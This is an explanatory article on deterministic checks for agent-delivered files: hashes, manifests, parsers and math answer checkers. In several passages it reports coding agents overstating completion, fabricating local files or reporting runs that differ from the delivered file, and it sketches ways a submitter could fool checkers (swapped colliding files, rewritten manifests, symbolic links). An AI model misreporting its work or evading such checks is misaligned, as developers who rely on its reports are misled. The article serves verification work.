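# Deterministic checks for model-generated artifacts: hashes, parsers, execution with frozen inputs, and negative mutation tests

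## What is being checked: artifacts, claims and verdicts

A deterministic check is ordinary code that inspects something and returns the same verdict whenever it inspects the same thing under the same conditions. Programmers have long applied such checks to human work, for example by comparing a downloaded file with a published fingerprint or running tests before a release. The same checks work on the output of AI models. They matter more now that language models work as agents, issuing commands on a computer and reading the results until they treat the task as finished. The agent then hands over its files with a short message about what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers rarely follow each step, so this message often becomes their main account of the work.

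For example, a user gives an agent a file called orders.csv with three rows (north 70, north 50, south 80) and asks for one total per region. The agent delivers a script, totals.py, and a result file, totals.json, which holds north 120 and south 80. The agent also writes, "I ran the script and the totals are correct."

An artifact is anything a model delivers that someone can store and inspect, such as a script, a result file, a dataset, a report or a proof. A claim is what the model says about the artifact. A checker (many papers say "verifier") is code that inspects an artifact and returns a verdict of accept or reject. The check is deterministic if the same artifact, inputs and environment always give the same verdict. The definition includes the environment because an unchanged script can pass one day and fail the next if it reads the clock or if a library it depends on changes.

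Before a deterministic checker can return a verdict on an English sentence such as "the totals are correct", someone has to turn it into conditions that code can test. That step requires judgement, even when everything after it is mechanical.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about artifacts fall into four kinds, and each needs its own evidence. An identity claim is about which bytes a file contains, such as that the file hasn't changed since the agent produced it. A form claim is about whether a file follows the rules of its format, such as that totals.json is valid JSON. A behaviour claim is about what a program does when it runs. A history claim is about what happened before delivery, such as "I ran it and got this".

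The kinds of claim are largely independent. The right file can be malformed, and a well-formed file can contain the wrong numbers. A script can compute totals correctly even if the agent never ran it.

History claims are the hardest to check because a past event can be checked only through the records it left. Running totals.py today shows what the script does today, which makes the agent's account plausible but doesn't prove what the agent did an hour ago. Sometimes, though, a record can refute a history claim. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. Comparing the files, which is an identity check, was enough to refute the model's claim about what it had done.

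The one-line message about the orders splits up as follows.

| Claim | Kind | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| These are the files the message is about, and orders.csv is unchanged | Identity | Comparing hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file's bytes |
| totals.json is valid JSON with one number per region | Form | A parser, the code that reads a format and rejects what breaks its rules |
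| For this orders.csv the result is north 120, south 80 | Behaviour, on one input | Comparing the file with totals from a trusted source |
| totals.py adds up the orders per region | Behaviour, in general | Running it on fixed inputs, then on changed ones |
| "I ran the script", and totals.json came out of that run | History | A log that the agent could not edit; a new run gives indirect support only |

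The agent never stated the first two claims, but the message makes no sense without them. The third and fourth are both readings of "the totals are correct", and one can be true when the other is false. A script with the numbers 120 and 80 typed into it would write a correct totals.json for this input and fail on any input with different totals. The phrase could also mean that these are the totals the user needed. Someone who knows what the figures are for has to decide, for example, whether cancelled orders belong in the sum.

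### Two errors, and where the right answer comes from

A checker commits a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong artifact, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. A checker that tests only whether totals.json exists will accept a file that wrongly gives north as 70. One that compares the file character by character with a stored answer will reject a file that lists south before north, although the order of names doesn't affect the totals. An acceptance can also be vacuous, if the checker returns it without making the comparison it reports.

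Software testing has an exact vocabulary for this. Testers call the part of a test that decides whether the result is right the test oracle, a term that goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle D as a function from a sequence of test activities (what the tester fed in and what came out) to true or false. They set beside it a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if

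D(a) ⇒ G(a),

so that whatever it accepts is right, and complete if

G(a) ⇒ D(a),

so that it accepts whatever is right. A sound checker therefore makes no false acceptances, and a complete one makes no false rejections. Either property alone comes cheap: a checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues hold that an oracle cannot in general have both. They also make D a partial function, which means that it need not return a verdict for every case. In practice this is worth copying. When a checker cannot open a file or finishes without a comparison, the honest output is "no verdict", and whoever built it should make sure that the next program in line does not read this as a pass.

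The ground truth is unavailable in all but trivial cases, so every checker needs a substitute. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns false for 1900, the checker needs the fact that 1900 was not a leap year to accept that answer. That fact is easy to get, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

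Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies and distinguished seven things a verdict can be based on: a written specification, the current code or its existing tests, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the program, criteria that a person supplies, obvious failures such as a crash, and a language model's own knowledge. Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without a specification.

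For the orders, a person can add 70 and 50, or a second script written by someone else can do it. The expected totals should not come from totals.json or from running totals.py, because the checker would then compare the agent's work with itself and accept any mistake the script makes consistently. A milder form of this weakness appears when one model writes several programs and the checker treats their agreement as the answer. Mughal and Bilal rank this below a comparison with an independently developed program. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) runs each test input through a panel of programs that have all passed earlier review, but it treats the result only as agreement within the panel, since accepted programs may share a hidden defect.

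### A language model as the judge

An alternative is to ask a second language model whether the files are right, which researchers call "LLM as a judge". This method is flexible and may be the best option for questions of style or relevance, but it does not solve the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal point out that the term describes a mechanism but doesn't specify what the verdict is based on. The judge may be relying on a specification, on someone's criteria or only on what it absorbed in training.

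A model judge is also not deterministic, even when its version is fixed and its temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in its output, is set to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, took both precautions with four judge models and gave each one identical comparisons ten times. On one benchmark, the rate at which verdicts flipped ranged from 0.13% for the most stable judge to nearly 10% for the least stable. For the main judge, the rate was about 40% on items where its verdict varied at all. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports similar figures for two older models. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% in one and from 13.9% to 7.9% in the other.

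These experiments mostly involved choosing the better of two answers, which is often a close call, so the rates may not apply to checking a sum of two numbers. Ayyagari also found that much of the noise averaged out over a whole benchmark, at least for the main judge, whose top-ranked sets of models stayed the same in all ten runs. But someone who has to accept or reject a single delivery can't average out the noise this way.

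A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (reliability above 0.95) but heavily biased by the order of the answers. They note that a judge that always picked the first answer would score perfectly on repeatability but be useless.

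The same holds for ordinary code. Suppose a checker skips the first row of every table because most tables begin with column headings. The orders.csv above has none, so the checker will compute north 50 and south 80 and reject the agent's correct file every time. Because the checker is deterministic, anyone can reproduce the wrong verdict, trace it to the line that skips the row, fix that line, and rerun the old cases to see whether the fix worked.

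### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents do test their own work, often at length, and it is fair to ask why the recipient should test it again.

One reason is that the reports are often partly wrong. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. The sessions came from public repositories whose developers had agreed to logging, so this rate may not apply to agents in general. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

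Few of these were entirely made up. In one session, the agent ran a code-checking tool but kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked and said no fixes had been applied. The agent then told the user that everything was clean. That line showed that the tool had run, but not whether it had found errors, and a later check found one. In another session, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking.

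Plain fabrication does occur, though it seems to depend on the circumstances. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen agent configurations small coding jobs that each offered a tempting shortcut, and most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. But *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 models tasks with broken tools or the wrong sources of information, and found that they typically guessed results, or even fabricated local files, without saying so. Admissions of failure look more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

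A second reason is that an agent's own tests can pass when its work is wrong. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of the misses by ten coding models came after the agent's own tests had passed. This figure does not show how often passing tests indicate correct work, because it excludes the passing runs that preceded correct work.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of agents' own checks with those of an official evaluator. The researchers ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs that comes with the evaluator, and obtained 2,669 recorded runs. In each recording, three language models located the first point at which the agent had a complete solution it could have handed in, and classified the result of the agent's first round of checks on that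 solution. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official evaluator on the solution. Replay gave a valid result in 98% of the cases they submitted.

| Question | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| How often did the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.53% |
| When its check exposed an error, how often was the solution wrong? | 92.65% |
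| How many wrong solutions did the checks catch? | 61.43% |
| When its check showed no error, how often was the solution right? | 51.52% |
| How many of the errors it caught did the agent repair? | 49.36% |

An agent that finds a fault in its own work is usually right, but one that finds none is right about half the time, because so many of the first solutions were wrong. On average, 31.93% were correct. Out of 1,000 solutions, then, about 319 are correct, and 90.25% of those, or 288, pass the agent's checks. The checks also miss 38.57% of the 681 wrong solutions, or about 263. So 288 of the 551 solutions that pass are correct, or 52%, which is close to the published average.

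The arithmetic also explains why a clean check was more reliable for some agents than for others. Qwen3.5-9B's first solutions were right only 12.02% of the time, and when its check was clean, the solution was correct in 29.75% of cases. Opus 4.8's first solutions were right 49.24% of the time, and a clean check meant a correct solution in 67.32% of cases. On this measure, better models are not better at catching their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 49.60% of its wrong solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B caught 69.75%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to see.

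The 51.52% figure describes the first round of checks on a first solution. It does not measure the reliability of the closing message, because the agents kept working, and by the end 57.34% of their solutions were right. Luo and colleagues also counted a command as a check even if it only confirmed that an output file existed. Language models assigned the labels, and they matched human-corrected labels in 77% to 87% of cases on a calibration set of only 20 recordings. All ten agents used the same software interface.

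Self-checking can still be useful, as one of the recorded runs shows. The task was to finish a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. The agent filled every gap in the proof and ran the compiler, which rejected it at line 13. The agent replaced two lines, compiled again, and got exit code 0, which conventionally signals success. The verdict came from the compiler, and anyone with the file can run the same command.

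## Hashes: are these the same bytes?

Rerunning the compiler on a proof checks the agent's work only if the file is the one the agent delivered. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Anyone who wrote down the digest last week can check today's file against it without keeping last week's copy. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Adding a single space to totals.json gives a completely different digest.

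### What makes a hash hard to fake

There are far more possible files than the 2^256 possible digests, so some different files must share a digest. A hash function is secure if nobody can find such files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves hash functions for federal use, and its *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved function should have. It gives the strength of each property in bits, where n bits means an attacker needs roughly 2^n operations to break it.

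| Property | What should be infeasible | Cost for SHA-256 | Cost for SHA-1, an older function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Finding a file that has a given digest | 2^256 | 2^160 |
| Second-preimage resistance | Finding a different file with the same digest as a given file | 2^256, less for long files | 2^160, less for long files |
| Collision resistance | Finding any two different files with the same digest | 2^128 | Below 2^80 |

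Collisions take less work to find because the attacker may choose both files. Among k files there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^256, so a match becomes likely at around 2^128 files. When the attacker must match a given file, the exponent falls from 256 by the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in that file. For a file of one gibibyte (2^24 blocks), the attack still takes about 2^232 hash computations, so the reduction makes no practical difference.

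The property that matters depends on who wrote the file. If the user supplied orders.csv and recorded its digest, an agent would need a second preimage to swap the file unnoticed. But the agent writes totals.py itself, so the hash must also be collision resistant. Otherwise the agent could in principle prepare two versions with the same digest, a harmless one for review and another to replace it later.

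Preimage resistance matters when a digest stands in for something secret, as when a benchmark publishes digests of its answers. It doesn't protect answers that people can guess. If both regional totals are whole numbers below 1,000, there are only a million possible files in a given layout, and a laptop can hash them all. Adding a long random value to the file before hashing prevents this.

MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer collision resistant. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017) presented the first known SHA-1 collision, which lets an attacker make two different PDF documents with the same digest. Leurent and Peyrin (2020) produced a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes endings that make the digests match. They created two keys for PGP, a system for signing and encrypting messages, that named different people but had colliding certificates,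 so anyone who vouched for the first key unknowingly vouched for the second. In their announcement, quoted in *Chosen-Prefix Collision for SHA-1* (2020), they said that every attack practical on MD5 was now practical on SHA-1.

An old SHA-1 digest of an honest file still has some value, because these attacks don't find a second file that matches an existing digest. But a SHA-1 digest isn't enough when the submitter wrote the file. NIST (2022) recommends that federal agencies move away from SHA-1 for all applications as soon as possible. Its policy encourages designers to use at least SHA-256 where systems have to work together.

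Coding agents often deliver their work through Git, a version-control system that still commonly identifies files and commits by SHA-1 hash. Software that accepts Git data from strangers can check for signs of a manufactured collision, in which two different files are built to have the same hash, but this slows hashing. Reis (2026), in *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection*, measured an existing library with this protection at 29% of the speed of plain SHA-1. A recipient who needs to rule out a swap between two such files can record SHA-256 digests alongside the commit identifier.

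SHA-256 still has a wide margin against collision attacks. It processes each block in 64 steps, and researchers test the margin by attacking versions with fewer steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, describe a collision attack on 36 steps that takes 2^58.1 operations, few enough to carry out in practice. Their attack on 38 steps needs 2^104.3, and their method gives no effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256.

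### Checksums, signatures and timestamps

A checksum, such as the CRC-32 value in a zip archive, is meant to catch accidental damage, such as a corrupted download. CRC-32 doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because it has only 32 bits and anyone can edit a file and then adjust four bytes to restore the original value.

A digital signature is a value computed from a digest and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that someone holding the secret key signed these bytes. A timestamp is a statement by an outside service that it received a digest at a certain time. The bytes must have existed by then, though they could be much older. A dated deposit in a public archive provides similar evidence. Hill (2026) says in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* that the paper's own deposit shows the text existed on 19 August 2026 "and nothing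 more".

Signatures and timestamps usually cover a digest rather than the whole file, so they fail if an attacker can produce collisions. In 2015, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 to generate signatures or timestamps.

### Building and checking a manifest

Most deliveries contain several files, so the recipient needs a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. A program can build one in four steps.

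1. Go through the delivery folder and its subfolders and list every file by its path within the folder.
2. Hash the raw bytes of each file, without converting line endings or characters.
3. Write the paths and hashes to the manifest in a fixed order.
4. Hash the manifest and store that digest outside the folder.

The manifest can't contain its own digest, because adding the digest would change the file. *Axient* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a proposal for packaging evidence about financial software, therefore stores the digest outside the text it covers. That one digest identifies the whole delivery.

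The recipient's checker works in the other direction.

1. Hash the manifest and compare the result with the stored digest. Stop if they differ.
2. For each entry, confirm that an ordinary file exists at that path inside the folder. Reject the delivery if one is missing.
3. Hash each file and reject the delivery if any digest differs from the manifest.
4. List the files that are actually in the folder and reject the delivery if any of them is not in the manifest.

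The search for unlisted files is easy to forget because every listed file can match without it. Suppose totals.py uses the line "import csv" to load Python's standard module for reading tables. Python normally looks in the script's own folder before its standard library, so if someone adds an unlisted csv.py to the delivery, Python will load that file instead. The script may then compute something else even though orders.csv, totals.py and totals.json all match their hashes.

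Established tools can leave this gap open by default. In-toto, a framework for recording the steps in producing software, allows unlisted files unless a list of rules ends with "DISALLOW \*". Hill points out that in-toto's specification recommends ending every list that way.

The checker also needs a list of required files from the recipient. If the agent writes the manifest and leaves out totals.py, comparing the folder against the manifest won't reveal that the file is missing. An empty manifest for an empty folder would also pass.

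### Who fixes the expected hash

A submitter who can write both the files and the manifest can always make them agree. Hill's paper gives an example involving VAC (Verifiable Agent Claims), a format for bundling evidence about what an agent achieved. Each bundle holds result files, their SHA-256 hashes and a set of headline numbers, and anyone can run the checker offline.

In 2026 an outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited the checker. One of his test bundles reported 9,999 verdicts when the evidence file recorded three. He replaced the contents of that file with the four characters "null", which is valid JSON for "no value", and put the new file's hash in the manifest. The checker accepted the bundle. The hash comparison worked, since the manifest held the altered file's hash. A separate defect let the bundle pass the recalculation of the headline numbers too, because there was nothing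 to compare them with.

The recipient has to store the expected hashes where the submitter can't change them. The user can hash orders.csv before the agent starts. totals.py and totals.json don't exist yet at that point, so the recipient records their hashes on delivery. Those hashes can later confirm that the script someone ran on Friday is the one a colleague reviewed on Monday, but not that the script is correct.

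An agent that can edit a repository can edit a manifest kept there, so it is safer to keep the manifest in a separate account or a read-only store. Having the agent sign the manifest wouldn't help, since it could sign an altered one too.

### Right bytes, wrong place

D'Erme later found that VAC's checker would accept a file from outside the bundle. He replaced a listed file with a symbolic link, a folder entry that points to a file elsewhere. The link pointed to an identical copy outside the bundle. The checker followed it, found the right hash and accepted the bundle, and also reported that the bundle was self-contained.

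Hill reproduced the fault with three comparison cases. The checker correctly rejected an unlisted file placed directly in the bundle and a listed file with one extra byte. It accepted the link, but when Hill deleted the outside file, it rejected the same bundle because a file was missing. The verdict therefore depended on a file that a recipient on another computer might not have. D'Erme also showed that the checker missed an unlisted file inside a linked folder because its search did not enter linked folders.

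A checker can prevent both faults by rejecting all links. Hill had not yet merged a fix when the paper appeared, because changing the checker would have altered the paper's measurements.

### Same content, different bytes

Hash comparisons also cause false rejections. Any difference in the bytes changes the digest, even if it makes no difference to the reader. One example is the order of the regions in totals.json. Windows programs often end a line of text with a carriage return and a line feed, where Linux programs use only the line feed. The letter é takes two bytes in UTF-8, the most common text encoding, and one in cp1252, an older Windows encoding. Archives and compiled programs often include the time they were created, so repeating a build a minute later can produce a different file. The bytes do differ in all these cases, so the rejection is false only if the claim was about the content.

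D'Erme found that the default installation of Git for Windows, which converts line endings when a user copies a repository, caused such a rejection in VAC. Hill made two copies that differed only in this setting. The checker accepted a valid sample bundle in the copy made without conversion. In the other copy, Git had rewritten all 14 files in the bundle, and the checker reported a mismatch for every file except the manifest, which lists the other 13. One line in a settings file fixed the problem by stopping Git from converting line endings. The project's nine automated test jobs had all run on Linux, where the fault did not appear.

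The conversion also hid a weakness in the project's tests. Hill keeps 20 deliberately corrupted bundles to show that the checker can reject them. The checker still rejected all 20 on the Windows copy, so the test appeared to pass. But it rejected 14 of them only because of side effects of the changed line endings, not for the intended reason.

Text encoding caused a different problem. Hashing raw bytes doesn't depend on the encoding, but checkers also read files as text. VAC's checker did this without specifying an encoding, so Python used the computer's default. D'Erme found that identical files got opposite verdicts on a computer using cp1252 and one using UTF-8, a serious fault in a checker meant to give a stranger the same answer as the author. D'Erme made a similar mistake during the audit when he decoded a file with his own computer's default encoding, which garbled every dash and section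 sign. VAC's byte-for-byte comparison of that file caught the error at once.

These incidents show that a checker can pass its author's tests and still fail on another person's computer. We can't tell from them how common such faults are, because Hill both wrote VAC and made the measurements.

### Canonical forms and reproducible builds

One remedy is canonical serialisation, which means rewriting data in a single agreed form before hashing it. For JSON there is a published scheme, RFC 8785, which sorts the keys, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. Both orderings of totals.json then become {"north":120,"south":80} and have the same hash. Nechepurenko uses this scheme for manifests. If S is the canonical text of the manifest without its own digest, and H is the hash function, the digest is

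h = H(S).

Canonicalisation requires a program to parse the file before hashing it, so a parsing error can affect the identity check. RFC 8785 also treats numbers as double-precision floating-point values, which can't represent every whole number above 2^53, so large identifiers have to be stored as strings. Canonicalisation discards differences that may matter to another program, so the hash of the raw file is worth keeping as well. Spreadsheets and PDFs are harder to canonicalise than JSON because they have many more ways to store the same content.

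A reproducible build always produces the same bytes from the same source code, tools and settings. To do this, developers replace the current time with a fixed value, put files in a fixed order and record the exact version of every tool. Someone else can then rebuild the program and compare digests to check whether the published source produces the program that people run.

This takes work because developers have to track down each source of variation and keep old versions of their tools available, and someone has to pay for the second build. Nechepurenko reports two clean runs that produced byte-identical file lists, but points out that two processes run by the same operator are not an independent review. Some computations vary slightly between machines however carefully people fix the settings, so comparing their results within a tolerance works better than comparing hashes.

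If harmless mismatches are frequent, people may get used to replacing the expected hash whenever a check fails, and the check then no longer catches real problems. *Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens* (Kim, 2026), a study of programs that control financial assets, uses a procedure that guards against this. It rejects attempts to overwrite an expected hash and distinguishes changes in packaging from changes in the code that runs.

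### What a matching hash proves

If a file's SHA-256 digest matches one that the recipient recorded independently, the file has the same bytes as the one the recipient hashed. An exception would require a collision or a second preimage, and nobody knows a practical way to find either.

A matching hash does not show that the contents are true. Kim proves this limit more generally by describing two worlds that differ in their legal facts, such as whether a sale took place, but give a program the same input, so the program can't tell them apart. Likewise, orders.csv has the same hash whether its figures of 70 and 50 for the north region are correct or mistyped.

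A match also does not identify the author. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone with a copy of totals.py can produce its digest. A signature adds evidence about who held a key, but the key holder may have signed someone else's work.

A match also doesn't prove that a particular program produced the file. Nechepurenko illustrates this with seven records that all carry the same hash because someone copied it from one prepared value. The hashes would agree whether the system had run correctly, run incorrectly or never run, so their agreement is no evidence about the run. An agent could type 120 and 80 into totals.json, copy the file to expected.json and truthfully report that the hashes match, without running totals.py.

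## Parsers: is the artifact well formed, and does the checker read it correctly?

Two copies of totals.json with the same hash contain the same bytes, but two programs can still read different totals from them if their parsers differ. A parser turns the bytes into values, such as a number for each region. Both the checker and the program that eventually uses the file need one. If they read the file differently, the checker's result applies to data that the user never sees.

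### Syntax, schema and meaning

An artifact can be wrong in its syntax, its fit to a schema, or its meaning. The syntax is right if the text follows the grammar of its format, which for JSON fixes where quotation marks, commas and brackets may go. The artifact fits its schema if it has the fields the schema requires and each value has the type the schema lists. The meaning is right if the values are correct. Here are four versions of totals.json that an agent might deliver for the orders.

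| Contents | Syntax | Schema (north and south, each a whole number) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| {"north": 120, "south": 80,} | Fails, because of the last comma | Not reached | Not reached |
| {"north": "120", "south": 80} | Passes | Fails, because "120" in quotation marks is text | Not reached |
| {"north": 50, "south": 80} | Passes | Passes | Fails, because 70 + 50 = 120 |
| {"north": 120, "south": 80} | Passes | Passes | Passes |

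A script would write the third version if it replaced a region's figure at each new row instead of adding to it. No schema of this kind can catch the mistake, because 50 is a valid whole number. The checker could compare the sum of the totals (130) with the sum of the order amounts (200), but it would then be going back to orders.csv and checking meaning. That comparison would also miss a wrong split, such as north 110 and south 90.

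The first two levels are still worth checking because they need no reference output, and a parser can usually identify the character where an error starts. These checks also help prevent errors in the later comparison. If a checker skips the schema and compares the text "120" with the number 120, it will report them as equal in some programming languages and unequal in others.

### Strict and lenient parsers

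A strict parser accepts only what the grammar allows, while a lenient one also accepts text with small errors, such as the extra comma in the first version. Both can conform to the standard, because *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) requires a parser to accept every text that follows the grammar and permits it to accept other forms too. For example, the grammar excludes the value NaN ("not a number"), but Python's standard JSON module reads it by default. A parser may also limit the size or nesting depth of a file, so even a correct file can load in one program and fail in another.

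A lenient parser is convenient in a text editor, but in a checker it causes false acceptances, where a file passes but the user's stricter program can't open it. A strict parser causes less trouble, since an agent can remove an extra comma in seconds.

It is worse when both programs open the file without complaint and read different things. Suppose the agent delivers this:

{"north": 120, "south": 80, "north": 50}

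The name "north" appears twice, which the JSON grammar allows. Bray's standard recommends unique names but doesn't require them, and warns that software behaves unpredictably when it receives duplicates, so the result depends on the parser. *JSON Lesson*, a 2013 blog post, had already compared three definitions of JSON. One didn't mention duplicates, one advised against them, and in the third the later value overwrites the earlier one.

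| Reader | What it gets for north |
|---|---|
| A parser that keeps the last value | 50 |
| A parser that keeps the first value | 120 |
| A text search for "north": 120 | A match |
| A parser that rejects duplicate names | An error |

Python, JavaScript and the command-line tool jq keep the last value, according to *Handling JSON objects with duplicate names in Python*. Hatlen (2017), in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that version 8.0.2 of the database MySQL kept the first value and discarded the rest. A checker built on that version, or on a text search, would accept the file above, but a user who opened it in Python would get 50.

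Duplicate names can get into a JSON object by accident. *Handling JSON objects with duplicate names in Python* describes a case in which a programmer copied an entry by hand, forgot to rename it, and then ran a script that silently erased the first of the two values. Python first reads the entries into a list of pairs and then builds a dictionary, which keeps one value per name. The programmer's fix raises an error if the dictionary is shorter than the list. The post calls this overkill for most projects, because programs write most JSON files and rarely repeat a name. There is more reason to include it in a checker for model-generated files, because models often write JSON directly as text and the fix takes only a few lines.

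### One reading for the checker and the user

The simplest way to prevent a disagreement is to give the checker the same parser, version, and settings as the program that will use the file. Both then get the same data, even from an odd file, but they also share the parser's bugs. The checker's author also often doesn't know which software the recipient will use.

In that case the format needs a normative grammar, a single written definition that settles every doubtful case, including duplicate names, and the checker should reject anything outside it. Some formats go further and require a canonical form. Many security protocols, for example, use a deterministic variant of CBOR, a binary relative of JSON, because they need a unique binary form. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) presents a formally verified parser for CBOR, which inherited the problem of duplicate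 names from JSON.

The checker can also write the data it has read to a new file and pass that on instead of the agent's file. This removes the duplicate and ensures that the user receives exactly the data that was checked. The new file has a different hash, which the recipient has to record.

In differential testing, testers give two parsers the same inputs and look for different results. This method misses any mistake that both parsers share. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies it to parsers for pickle, a Python format for storing objects. The paper also describes earlier work that compared fifteen URL parsers and showed how to use their differences to get past scanners that look for dangerous links.

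### Finding an answer in free text

A checker for mathematics problems often has to find the answer in a page of reasoning rather than read it from a named field in a file. It usually looks inside a marker such as `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. It then normalises what it found, for example by removing spaces, and compares the result with the reference answer.

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2. A checker that compares text accepts 1/2 but rejects 0.5 and `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX form of the same fraction. A checker that converts text to a number with Python's `float()` can read 0.5 but fails on both fractions. A checker that parses mathematical notation can recognise all three as the same number if it is set up to read LaTeX. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a checker that rejected 0.028672 when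 the reference answer was 448/15625, although the two are exactly equal.

Other cases need more than arithmetic. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) shows a checker rejecting 45° where the reference was π/4. The two are the same angle, but to match them the checker would have to take into account that the question asked for an angle.

Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 8,000 answers from several models to questions in four mathematics datasets, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. Its judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They repeated the test on a dataset covering subjects such as physics and finance. The table shows the share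 of correct answers that each checker rejected.

| Checker | Four mathematics datasets | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% to 22% | 14% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% to 14% | 8% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% to 12% | 7% | 53% |

The 14% figure in the paper's abstract matches the average for VERL, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers can interpret LaTeX and rejected about half as many correct answers. At least 99% of the mathematics answers that passed were correct, as were at least 98% of the science answers that passed. All three checkers rejected more correct answers on the hardest mathematics dataset, and the Hugging Face checker rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates for current models could differ.

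*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and also concludes that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. It cites a finding that changing only the method of extracting the answer can shift scores on MATH, a standard benchmark, by up to 10 points.

Published false-rejection rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The study with the 0.028672 example counted 52 false rejections and no false acceptances among 500 answers, or 10.4% of all answers. The rate would be higher as a share of correct answers, unless every answer was correct. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of the answers a checker rejected were correct, or about 87,000 of 226,000. Most of these were rejected because of differences in wording, formatting or notation. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the 38.5%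 as a share of all the model's responses.

A large share of a checker's rejections can be mistaken even when its error rate is modest. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of those, it rejects 80 correct answers along with the 200 wrong ones, so 29% of its 280 rejections are mistaken.

### Small settings with large effects

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false rejections without having anyone judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Because the value stays the same, a checker is wrong to reject any of these rewrites. Xin scored each of four checkers only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle.

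| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Inputs on which it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser based on DeepSeek-Math's | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs. Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in LaTeX mode, where a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection.

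These percentages don't predict error rates in ordinary use, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. Math-verify is also the Hugging Face checker in the previous table, and it rejected 5% to 12% of correct mathematics answers that a model had actually written. Xin also created 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare notation. Without them, the acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers swap ranks.

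The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. It crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them instead. Anyone who counts those cases as rejections will look for the fault in the comparison, when it lies in the parser. The cascade was also the only one of the four that accepted wrong answers that were off by one. It treats two numbers a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 × |b|,

where b is the reference. For a reference of 5,000 the permitted difference is 0.5, so 5,001 fails. For 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer for references below 10,000 and accepted every one from there up. The same rule would work for the small totals in our example and then fail without warning for a region with 12,000 in sales. Whole numbers call for an exact comparison.

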